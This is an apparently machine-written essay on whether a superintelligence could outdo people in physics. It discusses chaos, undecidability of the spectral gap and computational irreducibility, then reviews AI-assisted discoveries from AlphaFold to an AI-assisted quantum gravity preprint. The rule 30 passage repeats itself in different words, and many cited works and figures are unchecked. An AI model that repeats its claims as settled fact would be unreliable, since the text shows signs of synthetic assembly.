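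The program did less well with real measurements of how fast the universe has expanded. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022), the standard formula, derived from general relativity, ranked 38th on one set of data and 34th on another. The best-ranked formulas tended to be shorter. These rankings are weak grounds for abandoning general relativity, which also explains Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. When measurements are few or imprecise, a preference for simplicity can favour a formula that is too simple. A superintelligence that used the same ranking method on the same data would make the same mistake.

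### Einstein, Neptune and the Higgs boson

General relativity is still the best historical evidence that a great mind can discover new physics from existing data. Einstein knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, and that Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicted with special relativity. He also knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. His 1915 theory gave the right figure without being adjusted to fit. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry Einstein needed in 1854, and Urbain Le Verrier had reported the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859, so a greater mind might have found the theory decades earlier. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

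But astronomers had needed telescopes and many years of careful timing to find Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and the anomaly alone did not show that a new law was needed. Le Verrier had earlier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet called Vulcan that does not exist.

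Peter Higgs and other physicists proposed the mechanism that gives particles mass in 1964, also by reasoning. Their theory did not predict the Higgs boson's mass, and other theorists developed rival explanations that had no Higgs boson. In 2009, Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich used an argument about quantum gravity to predict a mass of about 126 billion electron volts. Other theorists had predicted many different masses. Physicists settled both questions in 2012, when they found the particle at the Large Hadron Collider with a mass of 125 billion electron volts. A superintelligence might have thought of the Higgs mechanism much sooner, and even of the right argument about the boson's mass, but it would have had difficulty showing that it was right without a collider.

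### Fifteen powers of ten

Quantum gravity is far more difficult to test. Physicists expect its effects to become strong at around the Planck energy,

√(*ħc*⁵/*G*) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ electron volts.

The Planck energy is about 9 × 10¹⁴ times the energy of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, which reach 1.36 × 10¹³ electron volts. With magnets of the same strength, the size of a ring grows in proportion to the energy of its particles, so the collider's 27-kilometre ring would have to be about 2,500 light years around. A superintelligence could design stronger magnets, but not ones a trillion times stronger.

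Noah Smith expects sparse data to limit AI and people alike, leaving both with little more than conjectures. According to Claude, in a conversation with Smith on Noahpinion, an AI could produce a thousand candidate theories of quantum gravity and have no data to choose between them.

Physicists have found some indirect ways to look for very high-energy physics. In some theories of quantum gravity, light of energy *E* travels slower than usual by a fraction of about *E* divided by the Planck energy. For a gamma ray of 31 billion electron volts, that fraction is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. In 2009, NASA's Fermi telescope detected a gamma ray of this energy from a burst whose light had travelled for about seven billion years. Allowing for the expansion of the universe, the gamma ray should have arrived just over a second late. It arrived less than a second after the burst began, which counts strongly against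 the simplest version of the idea.

Theories that unify the other forces at energies approaching the Planck energy predict that protons occasionally decay. Physicists in Japan have been watching for this since 1996 in a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water, which contains more than 10³⁴ protons. If a proton lasted 10³⁴ years on average, about one a year would decay there. Other physicists have proposed testing whether gravity alone can entangle two tiny diamonds. If it did, that would be good evidence that gravity obeys quantum rules, and the experiment would not need high energies. Each of these methods tests one consequence of a theory, so many theories would still be possible after physicists had used them all.

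Old measurements might also help test new theories. The Standard Model contains about 20 numbers, such as the strengths of the forces, that physicists have measured but cannot explain. If a theory with nothing to adjust gave one of them correctly to ten digits, the match would provide about 33 bits of evidence and would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. However, people can make up formulas to fit a known number. The astronomer Arthur Eddington argued that a constant related to the strength of electromagnetism was exactly 1/136, then changed this to 1/137 when measurements improved. A formula that takes 33 bits to write down gets no support from matching ten digits, but a short theory that gave all 20 numbers would be very convincing. A superintelligence could perhaps find one without any new experiments.

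If nobody can find evidence that distinguishes between theories of quantum gravity, neither machines nor people will be able to know which one is right. But this would not support the claim that humans could not understand the right theory.

### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading all the published research, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and an AI cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. He says that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" about subatomic particles. Scientists would still have to check simulations against the real thing. Kelly added in 2017 that a simulation can run faster than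 its subject only by leaving something out.

He is right about cells, but "nothing new" goes too far, since physicists learned something new in 1915 from old observations of Mercury. His example of thinkism, a forecast that an AI would solve protein folding within hours, also turned out to be partly right. AlphaFold works very quickly, but it learned from structures that experimenters had measured over several decades.

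*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often have the evidence for a discovery long before they make it. People had lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell until 1665. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but none is known to have flown before 1783. The reply also describes a portrait of Napoleon, six pixels by seven, that half the people in one study recognised. Its 168 bits were enough because those people already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one known face out of a million takes only about 20 bits, but nobody could work out an unfamiliar face in detail from so little. Similarly, a superintelligence would need much less evidence to choose between theories it had already thought of than to learn the details of something new.

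According to the reply, a superintelligence could also run experiments faster, with less material, and many at a time. One robotic system already tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Such experiments would help most in chemistry and biology, where they can be small and numerous. They would help much less in collider physics, because physicists cannot replace one large ring with many small ones.

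A greater mind could also choose better experiments, which can greatly reduce the number needed but not eliminate the need for them. Machines already design some experiments. Suppose that one of 27 coins is heavier than the rest. Someone who compares two coins at a time on a balance may need 13 weighings to find it. Someone who starts with nine coins on each side needs only three, because each weighing narrows the search to a third of the remaining coins. No mind could be sure of finding the coin in two weighings, because each weighing has three possible outcomes, and two weighings therefore have only nine, too few to distinguish 27 coins.

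Kelly's objection to simulations is more convincing for fundamental laws than for emergent principles. A simulation contains only the laws put into it, so it cannot by itself reveal a new fundamental law. But if Carroll is right that physicists already know the equations for ordinary matter, simulations could reveal new emergent principles. Laughlin and Pines doubted that anyone could discover superconductivity from those equations without experiments. But with a powerful enough computer, a superintelligence could simulate a cold metal, see the current flow without resistance, and start looking for the reason.

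## What no intelligence could compute or predict

A computer powerful enough to simulate that metal exactly may be impossible to build, because the computation required grows enormously with the number of electrons. This is one of several limits on every mind that works by computation, including a superintelligence. In chaotic systems, tiny errors soon ruin a forecast. Some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case. Others are intractable, meaning that the known or possible algorithms take impractically long as the problem grows. Some systems may also have no shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them.

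### Chaos in a game of pinball

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, works through a simple case. A ball bounces between three disks arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 centimetres.

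Suppose that the ball is heading for a point slightly to one side of a disk's centre, and that its sideways position is uncertain by a small distance *d*. The disk is curved, so the angle at which the ball strikes it is uncertain by at least *d*/*R*. The ball leaves at the same angle as it arrives, which doubles the uncertainty in its new direction to 2*d*/*R*. When it reaches the next disk, its position is therefore uncertain by at least

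*L* × 2*d*/*R* = 5*d*.

Every bounce multiplies the uncertainty by five or more. If someone knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres.

This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one.

Heninger says that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than this, but that limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, though heat and the roughness of the metal would limit precision well before that. Even this ten-million-fold improvement on Heninger's limit would add only ten bounces to the prediction. Someone who aims to the nearest millimetre can predict about two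 bounces, and a superintelligence might predict 12 or even 22. To predict 50, it would need to know the ball's position to within a distance 10²² times smaller than a proton.

Heninger and Johnson give the weather as a more familiar example in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). After about ten days, detailed forecasts are less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better measurements extend a forecast only slightly, for the same reason that they let us predict only a few more bounces. The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details are not, but in some systems the averages also change unpredictably. Single neurons can also behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think even a superintelligence probably could not predict some important aspects of human behaviour.

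*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that such arguments tend to prove too much, because the same reasoning would imply that humans cannot plan successfully in a chaotic world, yet they do. Heninger describes, for example, how expert pinball players mostly avoid the unpredictable part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that bring it back. A superintelligence could likewise choose plans that mostly avoid what it cannot predict. Even the unpredictable part of the table is not hard to understand, since school geometry covers every bounce.

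### The spectral gap

A material's ground state is its state of lowest energy. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift the material from its ground state to the next state. Without a gap, an arbitrarily small amount of energy can disturb the material, and distant parts of it may behave in a coordinated way. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible material, whether it has a gap.

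Their materials are flat, infinite grids of particles. Each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours, and the interactions are the same everywhere, so a short list of numbers describes the whole material. Cubitt and colleagues chose these numbers so that the ground state records every step of a Turing machine's computation and has extra energy if the machine ever stops. A single copy of the machine would not be enough, because its extra energy shrinks towards zero as the material grows. They therefore added a pattern, like a tiling that never repeats, which contains squares of larger and larger sizes. A copy of the machine runs along one edge of every square. If the machine stops, it stops in all the squares that are large enough, and the extra energy adds up.

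The material has a large gap if the machine stops and no gap if it runs forever. An algorithm that could always determine whether a material has a gap could also determine whether any given program will stop, which Turing proved impossible.

The theorem is about infinite materials. Every real sample is finite, so a computer could calculate its gap, given enough time and memory. Physicists often calculate the gap for larger and larger pieces and then extrapolate, but Cubitt and colleagues showed that the extrapolation can be badly wrong. Some of their materials appear to have no gap until they reach a certain size, when a large gap suddenly opens. No algorithm can work out that size in general.

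Physicists can still determine whether some infinite materials have a gap. They have proved that some well-known models have one and that others do not. Cubitt and colleagues also showed that the axioms of mathematics leave the question open for some materials, but they could not identify one. They describe their models as highly artificial, and did not know whether the result would still hold if the models were changed slightly.

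Other researchers later proved a similar theorem for one-dimensional chains, using markers that divide the chain into segments. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) showed in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that if the energy of each marker is raised by any amount, however small, a computer can decide whether there is a gap by checking chains up to a fixed length. Real materials always contain small imperfections, so this is a reason to doubt that the theorem describes anything in a laboratory.

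Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) strengthened the theorem in another way in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*. Earlier proofs depended on what happens at the edges of a finite piece, but these researchers proved that the problem is still undecidable for an infinite chain without edges. They also found an algorithm that computes upper bounds on the gap. The bounds get as close to the true value as one likes, but in general nobody can tell how close they are.

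Xu and colleagues applied their algorithm to the kagome antiferromagnet, a magnet whose atoms form a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Simulations in 2011 suggested that it has a gap, and others in 2017 suggested that it does not. Using the algorithm, they proved that any gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbouring atoms. This bound does not settle the dispute, but a finite calculation guarantees it for an infinite material, even though the general problem is undecidable.

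### Ten electrons on a coarse grid

Quantum mechanics assigns an amplitude to every possible arrangement of a group of electrons. A water molecule has ten electrons. Suppose that a chemist divides the space around it into a coarse grid with ten points along each side, or 1,000 points in all. One electron needs 1,000 amplitudes, one for each point. Two electrons need a million, one for each pair of points, and ten need

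1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰.

Electrons are identical, so a computer need not separately store arrangements that differ only in which electron is where. That still leaves about 2.6 × 10²³ amplitudes, even ignoring spin. At 16 bytes each, they would fill about four trillion one-terabyte drives.

Chemists nevertheless calculate the properties of water very well. One of their main methods is density functional theory, which Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Sham developed in the 1960s. It uses only the density of electrons at each point, so the grid needs 1,000 numbers instead of 10³⁰. The ground state energy is the lowest value, over all possible densities *ρ*, of

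*V*[*ρ*] + *F*[*ρ*].

*V* is the energy the electrons have because of the nuclei and any outside fields. *F*, the universal functional, gives the energy from their motion and the repulsion between them, and is the same for every molecule and material. With an exact and fast way of computing *F*, chemists could find the ground state energy of almost anything, but they have to use approximations.

Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, explain why they probably always will. They studied electrons that hop between the sites of a grid, in a magnetic field that can vary from site to site. Finding the electrons' ground state energy precisely is as hard as any problem in a class called QMA. If the answer to such a problem is yes, a quantum computer can quickly check a proof of it, but probably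 cannot find the answer quickly without one. A fast, exact *F* would let an ordinary computer solve every problem in the class. Hardly anyone believes this is possible, and if it isn't, no superintelligence will have such an *F*.

But this result concerns the hardest cases and high precision. Schuch and Verstraete point out that chemists usually need much less precision, and that density functional theory is highly successful. They also proved that an older method, Hartree-Fock, is intractable in the worst case, yet chemists still use it widely. Similarly, AlphaFold succeeds with most proteins, although simplified versions of the folding problem are intractable in the worst case.

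The cases found in nature are often the easier ones, because a material is itself a quantum system. If even a quantum computer would take billions of years to find a material's ground state, the material is unlikely to reach it by cooling. It will probably get stuck in some other state, as glass does, and nobody will observe the ground state. Similarly, a protein that took that long to fold would be useless to a cell.

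Quantum computers would raise some of these limits. Ten bits can label 1,000 grid points, so at ten bits per electron, about 100 quantum bits could hold all 10³⁰ amplitudes for the ten electrons. A quantum computer could then simulate how the electrons move, which quickly becomes impractical on an ordinary computer as the number of electrons grows. But it could not print out all the amplitudes, because measuring 100 quantum bits yields only 100 ordinary bits. People could use such a machine just as a superintelligence could.

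### Systems that have no shortcut

People can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without following the Moon through every orbit. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that many systems allow no such shortcut. He regards every natural process as a computation, and predicting it as another computation. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, no predictor's computations are more sophisticated than the system's own. So in many cases, neither people nor AI can predict the outcome without working through the steps. He calls this computational irreducibility.

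Two simple rules show the difference. Both start from a row of white cells with a single black one in the middle, and update all the cells at once at every step. Under the first rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. The pattern stays symmetrical, so the middle cell's neighbours always match, and the middle cell is white from the first step onwards. Anyone can therefore give its colour after a billion steps.

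The second rule, which Wolfram calls rule 30, is almost as short:

- If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black.
- If its left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only if it and its right neighbour are both white.

Rule 30 repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black and both the cell and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and either the cell or its right neighbour is black. Otherwise the cell becomes white. If the row starts with a single black cell in the middle, that cell is black, white, black, black, black, white and white over the next seven steps, with no obvious pattern. If rule 30 is irreducible, no shortcut exists, and finding the middle cell's colour after a billion steps means working through all of them.

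Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a system of this type. He trained a network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. The failure of one fairly small network to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists, and Wolfram accepts that further training might have improved its predictions.

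Computer scientists have proved that some computations have no substantial shortcut. Wolfram makes the much stronger claim that such computations are common in nature. He supports it partly with his Physics Project, which tries to derive the laws of physics from simple rules. The physicist Daniel Harlow told Scientific American that the project's successes were "at best, qualitative", and Aaronson complained that Wolfram had put in the physics he claimed to derive.

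Even if Wolfram is right, science still has plenty to do. He thinks that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of the system that are easy to predict, and he expects AI to help find them. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts but not faster computers. A chip that applies a rule a billion times a second can stay ahead of a natural process that takes a second per step. People can also understand a system completely without being able to predict what it will do, as with rule 30, which takes only two sentences to state.

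### Oracles and the ladder of machines

Wolpert uses the limits of logic and computation to argue that there could always be minds above ours. Mathematicians can add one of Gödel's unprovable truths to a formal system as a new axiom, but the stronger system then has its own unprovable truth, and so on without end.

Computers form a similar ladder. A machine with an oracle, a hypothetical device that instantly determines whether any ordinary program will stop, could work out which of Cubitt and colleagues' materials have a gap. But it could not always determine whether programs that *use the oracle* will stop. That would require a second, stronger oracle, and a third would be needed for programs that use the second. Wolpert infers that however much people improve their minds, they will remain more limited than the minds on higher rungs.

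The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that anything can occupy the higher rungs. A superintelligence could occupy them only if the laws of physics allowed someone to build an oracle. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that they almost certainly do not. Fox agrees with Deutsch that no physical process computes anything that a Turing machine cannot, because a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. In one of Fox's examples, someone stores a message in entangled particles, throws them into a black hole and decodes the radiation that comes out. On this argument, even that process would compute nothing that a Turing machine could not.

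*Hypercomputation*, a survey of proposed machines more powerful than Turing's, describes principles like Fox's as constraints "that our universe may or may not obey". But if Fox is right, a superintelligence could compute only what a person with a laptop could, given enough time and memory. It may add new axioms faster than people do, but without an oracle it would have no more of a sure method than they have for knowing which axioms are true.

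Even a working oracle would give the strong claim little support. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Someone could write a program that looks for an exception and stops if it finds one, then ask the oracle whether the program ever stops. If the answer were no, the conjecture would be true. People would understand what they had learned, but not why it was true.

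### Undecidability and a theory of everything

Some physicists think undecidability puts a complete theory of physics out of reach. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for drawing conclusions, and apply three theorems to it. Gödel's theorem implies that the system cannot prove some truths, and Alfred Tarski's implies that it cannot define truth for its own statements. Faizal and colleagues take Gregory Chaitin's theorem to mean that the system cannot settle any statement above a certain level of complexity.

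They conclude that no wholly algorithmic theory of everything is possible, and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They instead propose a "Meta-Theory of Everything", which adds "non-algorithmic understanding" to the axioms and rules. They suggest that people may have such understanding, citing John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no formal system proves.

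Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that Faizal and colleagues confuse what a theory can prove with what its rules can produce. In the Game of Life, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. A computer can still run the game, because it doesn't need that answer to compute the next step. The universe could work the same way. To show that no algorithm could reproduce it, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that some physical process depends on solving an undecidable problem, and nobody has found such a process. Wolpert's *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

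Redden's reply is convincing. Physicists who hope for a theory of everything usually want a complete set of basic laws, not proofs of every truth about their consequences. The unprovable truths in Gödel's theorem are also statements about whole numbers. Faizal and colleagues say these truths correspond to physical facts, such as the exact states of black holes, but do not show that they do. Their best evidence is that some properties of materials, such as the spectral gap, are undecidable, but the known proofs of this concern idealised, infinite systems.

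Their use of Chaitin's theorem is also mistaken. The theorem shows that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string of digits has a shortest description longer than some fixed length. The system can still prove very complex statements. For example, it can easily prove that a number with a trillion random digits equals itself.

Against Professional Philosophy's *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) objects that Faizal and colleagues never define "non-algorithmic understanding", so they only name what lies beyond the limit. Their appeal to Lucas and Penrose does not help much. People can see that Gödel's statement is true *if* the system is consistent, but a computer can prove that too. To know that the statement is true, people would have to know that the system is consistent, which they have no infallible way of knowing.

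If Faizal and colleagues were right, the chimpanzee comparison would be reversed, because people could grasp truths that no superintelligence running on an ordinary computer could reach.

### How close people are to the limits

A limit that applies to every mind may still be far above human intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum or that it is far below it. He also notes that AI often uses rules of thumb to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case, though some problems are hard even to approximate well.

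How much a superintelligence could improve on human performance probably varies greatly from task to task. It couldn't play noughts and crosses better than people, who can already play perfectly. Chaos limits long-range weather forecasting, so a superintelligence might extend forecasts by some days but not by a year. Where such limits leave little room for improvement, people and machines are close to equal, contrary to what the chimpanzee comparison suggests.

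Designing molecules is different. A protein of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each place, can have any of

20¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹³⁰

sequences. No mind could examine them all. But a designer needs only one that works, and BindCraft often finds one after trying a tiny fraction of them. None of the known limits on computation implies that such methods are close to the best possible.

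## What AI has discovered in physics and chemistry so far

AI systems have already made discoveries in physics and chemistry that people had tried and failed to make. None of the best-known discoveries seems to have required a concept that people lacked, although physicists sometimes needed months to work out why an AI system's answer was right.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the most widely used of these systems. In 2020, its second version entered a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable in accuracy to an experimental result. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

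AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. Given a new sequence, it collects similar sequences from other species and looks for positions that tend to change together. Suppose the 30th and 85th amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. Biologists had used such clues since the 1990s. AlphaFold combines many of these clues and makes the resulting distances fit together in three dimensions.

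AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain gets there, so it is not a theory of how proteins fold. In 2022, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues compared the folding routes implied by AlphaFold and seven other programs with laboratory measurements. The programs did worse than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. But James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in the same year that AlphaFold could distinguish good candidate structures from bad ones without using any related sequences. It may therefore have learned roughly how a protein's energy depends on its shape.

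AlphaFold probably provides the best example so far of the kind of regularity Noah Smith describes, one that is useful but that nobody can state briefly. The program stores it in about 93 million adjustable numbers. A chemist can still understand what a predicted structure means and test it with X-rays.

### Experiments designed by machines

The physicist Mario Krenn built a program called Melvin while working in Vienna. It combined the standard parts of optics experiments, such as crystals, mirrors and beam splitters, and calculated what each combination would do to light. In 2016, one of its designs seemed to entangle several photons in a way Krenn thought impossible, and he suspected a bug. He eventually realised that the design relied on a trick from the early 1990s. Two crystals can each emit a pair of photons, and if the experimenter lines up the photons' paths exactly, nobody can tell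 which crystal a pair came from. Physicists had not thought of using this to build complicated entangled states. Krenn and his colleagues worked out the general principle, and experimenters have since used it in the laboratory.

Krenn later applied a similar method to gravitational-wave detectors. The two detectors of the American observatory LIGO send laser light along arms four kilometres long and look for changes in length much smaller than a proton. In 2025, Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari described a program that adjusts the mirrors, lasers and distances in a simulated detector to reduce its noise. They published 50 designs that outperformed the best human ones. For some kinds of signal, the improvement would let astronomers observe a volume of space up to 50 times as large. A gravitational wave gets weaker in proportion to the distance it has travelled, and volume grows with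 the cube of distance, so this means detecting signals weaker by a factor of

∛50 ≈ 3.7.

Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* that the early designs looked like nothing a person would make. One added a three-kilometre ring where light circulated before reaching the detector. His team took months to understand that the ring reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. He estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if its builders had known of the idea, which would have let it observe a third to a half more space. These gains come from simulations, since nobody has built one of the new detectors.

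In both cases the program worked with parts and equations that physicists had given it. People had not thought of the arrangements it found, but they could calculate what each one would do, and they worked out why the ones they studied closely worked.

### One-sided forces in a dusty plasma

A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it. Saturn's rings contain dusty plasma, and physicists can make it in a vacuum chamber. In 2025, Wentao Yu, Justin Burton, Ilya Nemenman and colleagues at Emory University filmed the particles in a dusty plasma in three dimensions and trained a neural network to predict their accelerations.

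The researchers built some physics into the network, with separate parts for the drag of the gas, the forces from the surroundings and the forces between pairs of particles. They did not require the forces within a pair to be equal and opposite. The trained network accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the particles' accelerations. The researchers also used it to infer each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the answers agreed.

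The network's results showed that when one particle floats above another, the upper one attracts the lower one, but the lower one repels the upper one. Positive ions streaming downwards gather in a wake beneath the upper particle and attract the lower one. This doesn't break Newton's third law, because the surrounding plasma absorbs the leftover momentum.

Physicists already knew that such one-sided forces existed, but the network measured them precisely enough to correct two common assumptions. A particle's charge is not simply proportional to its size, and the distance over which the force between particles fades depends on their size. Machine analysis of new measurements revealed more about the forces of nature in this case than in any of the others. Even so, the findings concern familiar quantities, and the researchers could state them in a few sentences.

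### A formula for gluons

Gluons carry the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. As with the two slits, physicists describe a collision between gluons by an amplitude. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on which way it spins around its direction of motion. Textbooks usually say that if only one gluon has minus helicity, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation, except in a special case with three gluons.

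Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, showed that these amplitudes are not always zero. The usual argument that they are zero gives each of the *n* gluons a vector that describes its polarisation. Each vector has to combine with another of these vectors or with a momentum. Physicists can choose the vectors so that none combines with another, and then all *n* need a momentum. The calculation supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta, so the amplitude must be zero. But the choice breaks down if the gluons' momenta line up in a certain way. This alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a space with two dimensions of time, so it cannot occur with ordinary momenta in our space-time.

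The amplitudes in this special case depend only on signs. For four gluons, the essential part is

*A* = ½(*s*₂₃*s*₄₁ + *s*₁₂*s*₃₄),

where each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons it refers to. Three gluons need one term, four need two, five need eight and six need 32. The physicists had a method for calculating every case but wanted a simple formula. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed one for the case where a single minus gluon decays into any number of plus gluons. It replaces the long sum with a product of *n* − 2 simple factors, so the answer is always 1, −1 or 0.

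An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), this took 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking the result by hand and writing it up. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, said they might have found a clever trick the next day, or never. His co-author Alexandru Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

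Other physicists have built on the result. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends it to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. For five gravitons, one part of the formula has 44 terms when written out in full, but in one region the whole amplitude is a product of three short factors. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains why the amplitudes are zero outside the special alignment.

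The formula is short, and physicists can prove it with a method from the 1980s. The AI found a pattern that experts had missed, but the pattern involves only ideas they already had.

### A proposal for quantum gravity

Quantum gravity is a better place to look for a missing concept, because physicists have sought an accepted theory for nearly a century without success. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a preprint, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, written after months of work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The preprint proposes a quantum theory of gravity in a universe without matter. The work used about 400 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

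The proposal starts from an earlier event and a later one. Light spreading out from the first and light converging on the second enclose a region called a causal diamond. Chandrasekaran describes gravity using data on the boundary of this region. He first solves the equations in Einstein's theory that restrict this data, then applies quantum rules to what remains. Physicists can join neighbouring diamonds by matching the data where the diamonds meet.

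Earlier calculations with gravitons often gave infinite answers. Chandrasekaran obtains a finite one for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, because he does not treat gravity as a series of small corrections. A simpler example shows how this can help. The integral

∫₀^∞ e^(−*gx*) / (1 + *x*) d*x*

is finite for every positive *g*, and equals about 4.1 when *g* is 0.01. But someone who expands it in powers of *g* starts with the integral of 1/(1 + *x*), which is infinite. The infinity comes from the expansion and not from the original problem.

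Chandrasekaran also derives the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, which says that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area in suitable units. This is an important check, but other approaches to quantum gravity also reproduce the formula in at least some cases, so it is weak evidence that this one is right. He also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, along with the first quantum corrections to them.

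Reactions to the preprint were mixed. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but writes that the preprint "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He objects to starting from a classical theory and adding quantum rules. The order in which position and momentum are multiplied matters in quantum physics but not in classical physics, so one classical theory can lead to several different quantum theories, some of which may not reproduce general relativity.

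General relativity gives the same physics whatever coordinates one uses, and Chandrasekaran takes this as an axiom of the quantum theory. A critic quoted in the Russian article *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) objects that Chandrasekaran does not prove that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* adds that the preprint itself calls one step heuristic, and that the theory predicts nothing measurable at present. It also notes that Oppenheim defends a rival theory.

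Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed the preprint as a publicity stunt, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said that much of it overlaps with published ideas. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more positive and pointed out that so much work would once have taken years. Kajuri thinks the preprint makes some progress but does not solve the problem, according to 张 (2026) in *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议*.

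Chandrasekaran works at OpenAI as well as Stanford, and OpenAI supplied the computing power. He has not said in detail which calculations and proofs came from the model. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he generally divides the work so that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges the answers, while AI agents develop calculations and try alternatives. Causal diamonds, light cones and the rules for joining regions were already in the literature, so even if the proposal succeeds, it would be an example of AI helping a person combine existing concepts.

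### When the mathematics is right but the physics is uncertain

A computer checked every step of the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared the same week. That kind of check is not enough for a theory of gravity, which must describe the world as well as follow from its assumptions.

Physicists can calculate the Standard Model's strong force by dividing space-time into a grid, or lattice, but the weak force has been very hard to put on a lattice because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. In October 2026, the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who was visiting OpenAI for a year, posted a possible solution. *AI and Chiral Fermions*, on Woit's blog, quotes his account of the work. Craig proposed extending a method that Martin Lüscher had developed in 1998 for a simpler case. GPT-6 Astra then helped him revise the strategy and produced most of the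 proof. Craig had apparently never written about lattice theory before, so the model supplied expertise that he lacked, but he chose the problem and came up with the approach.

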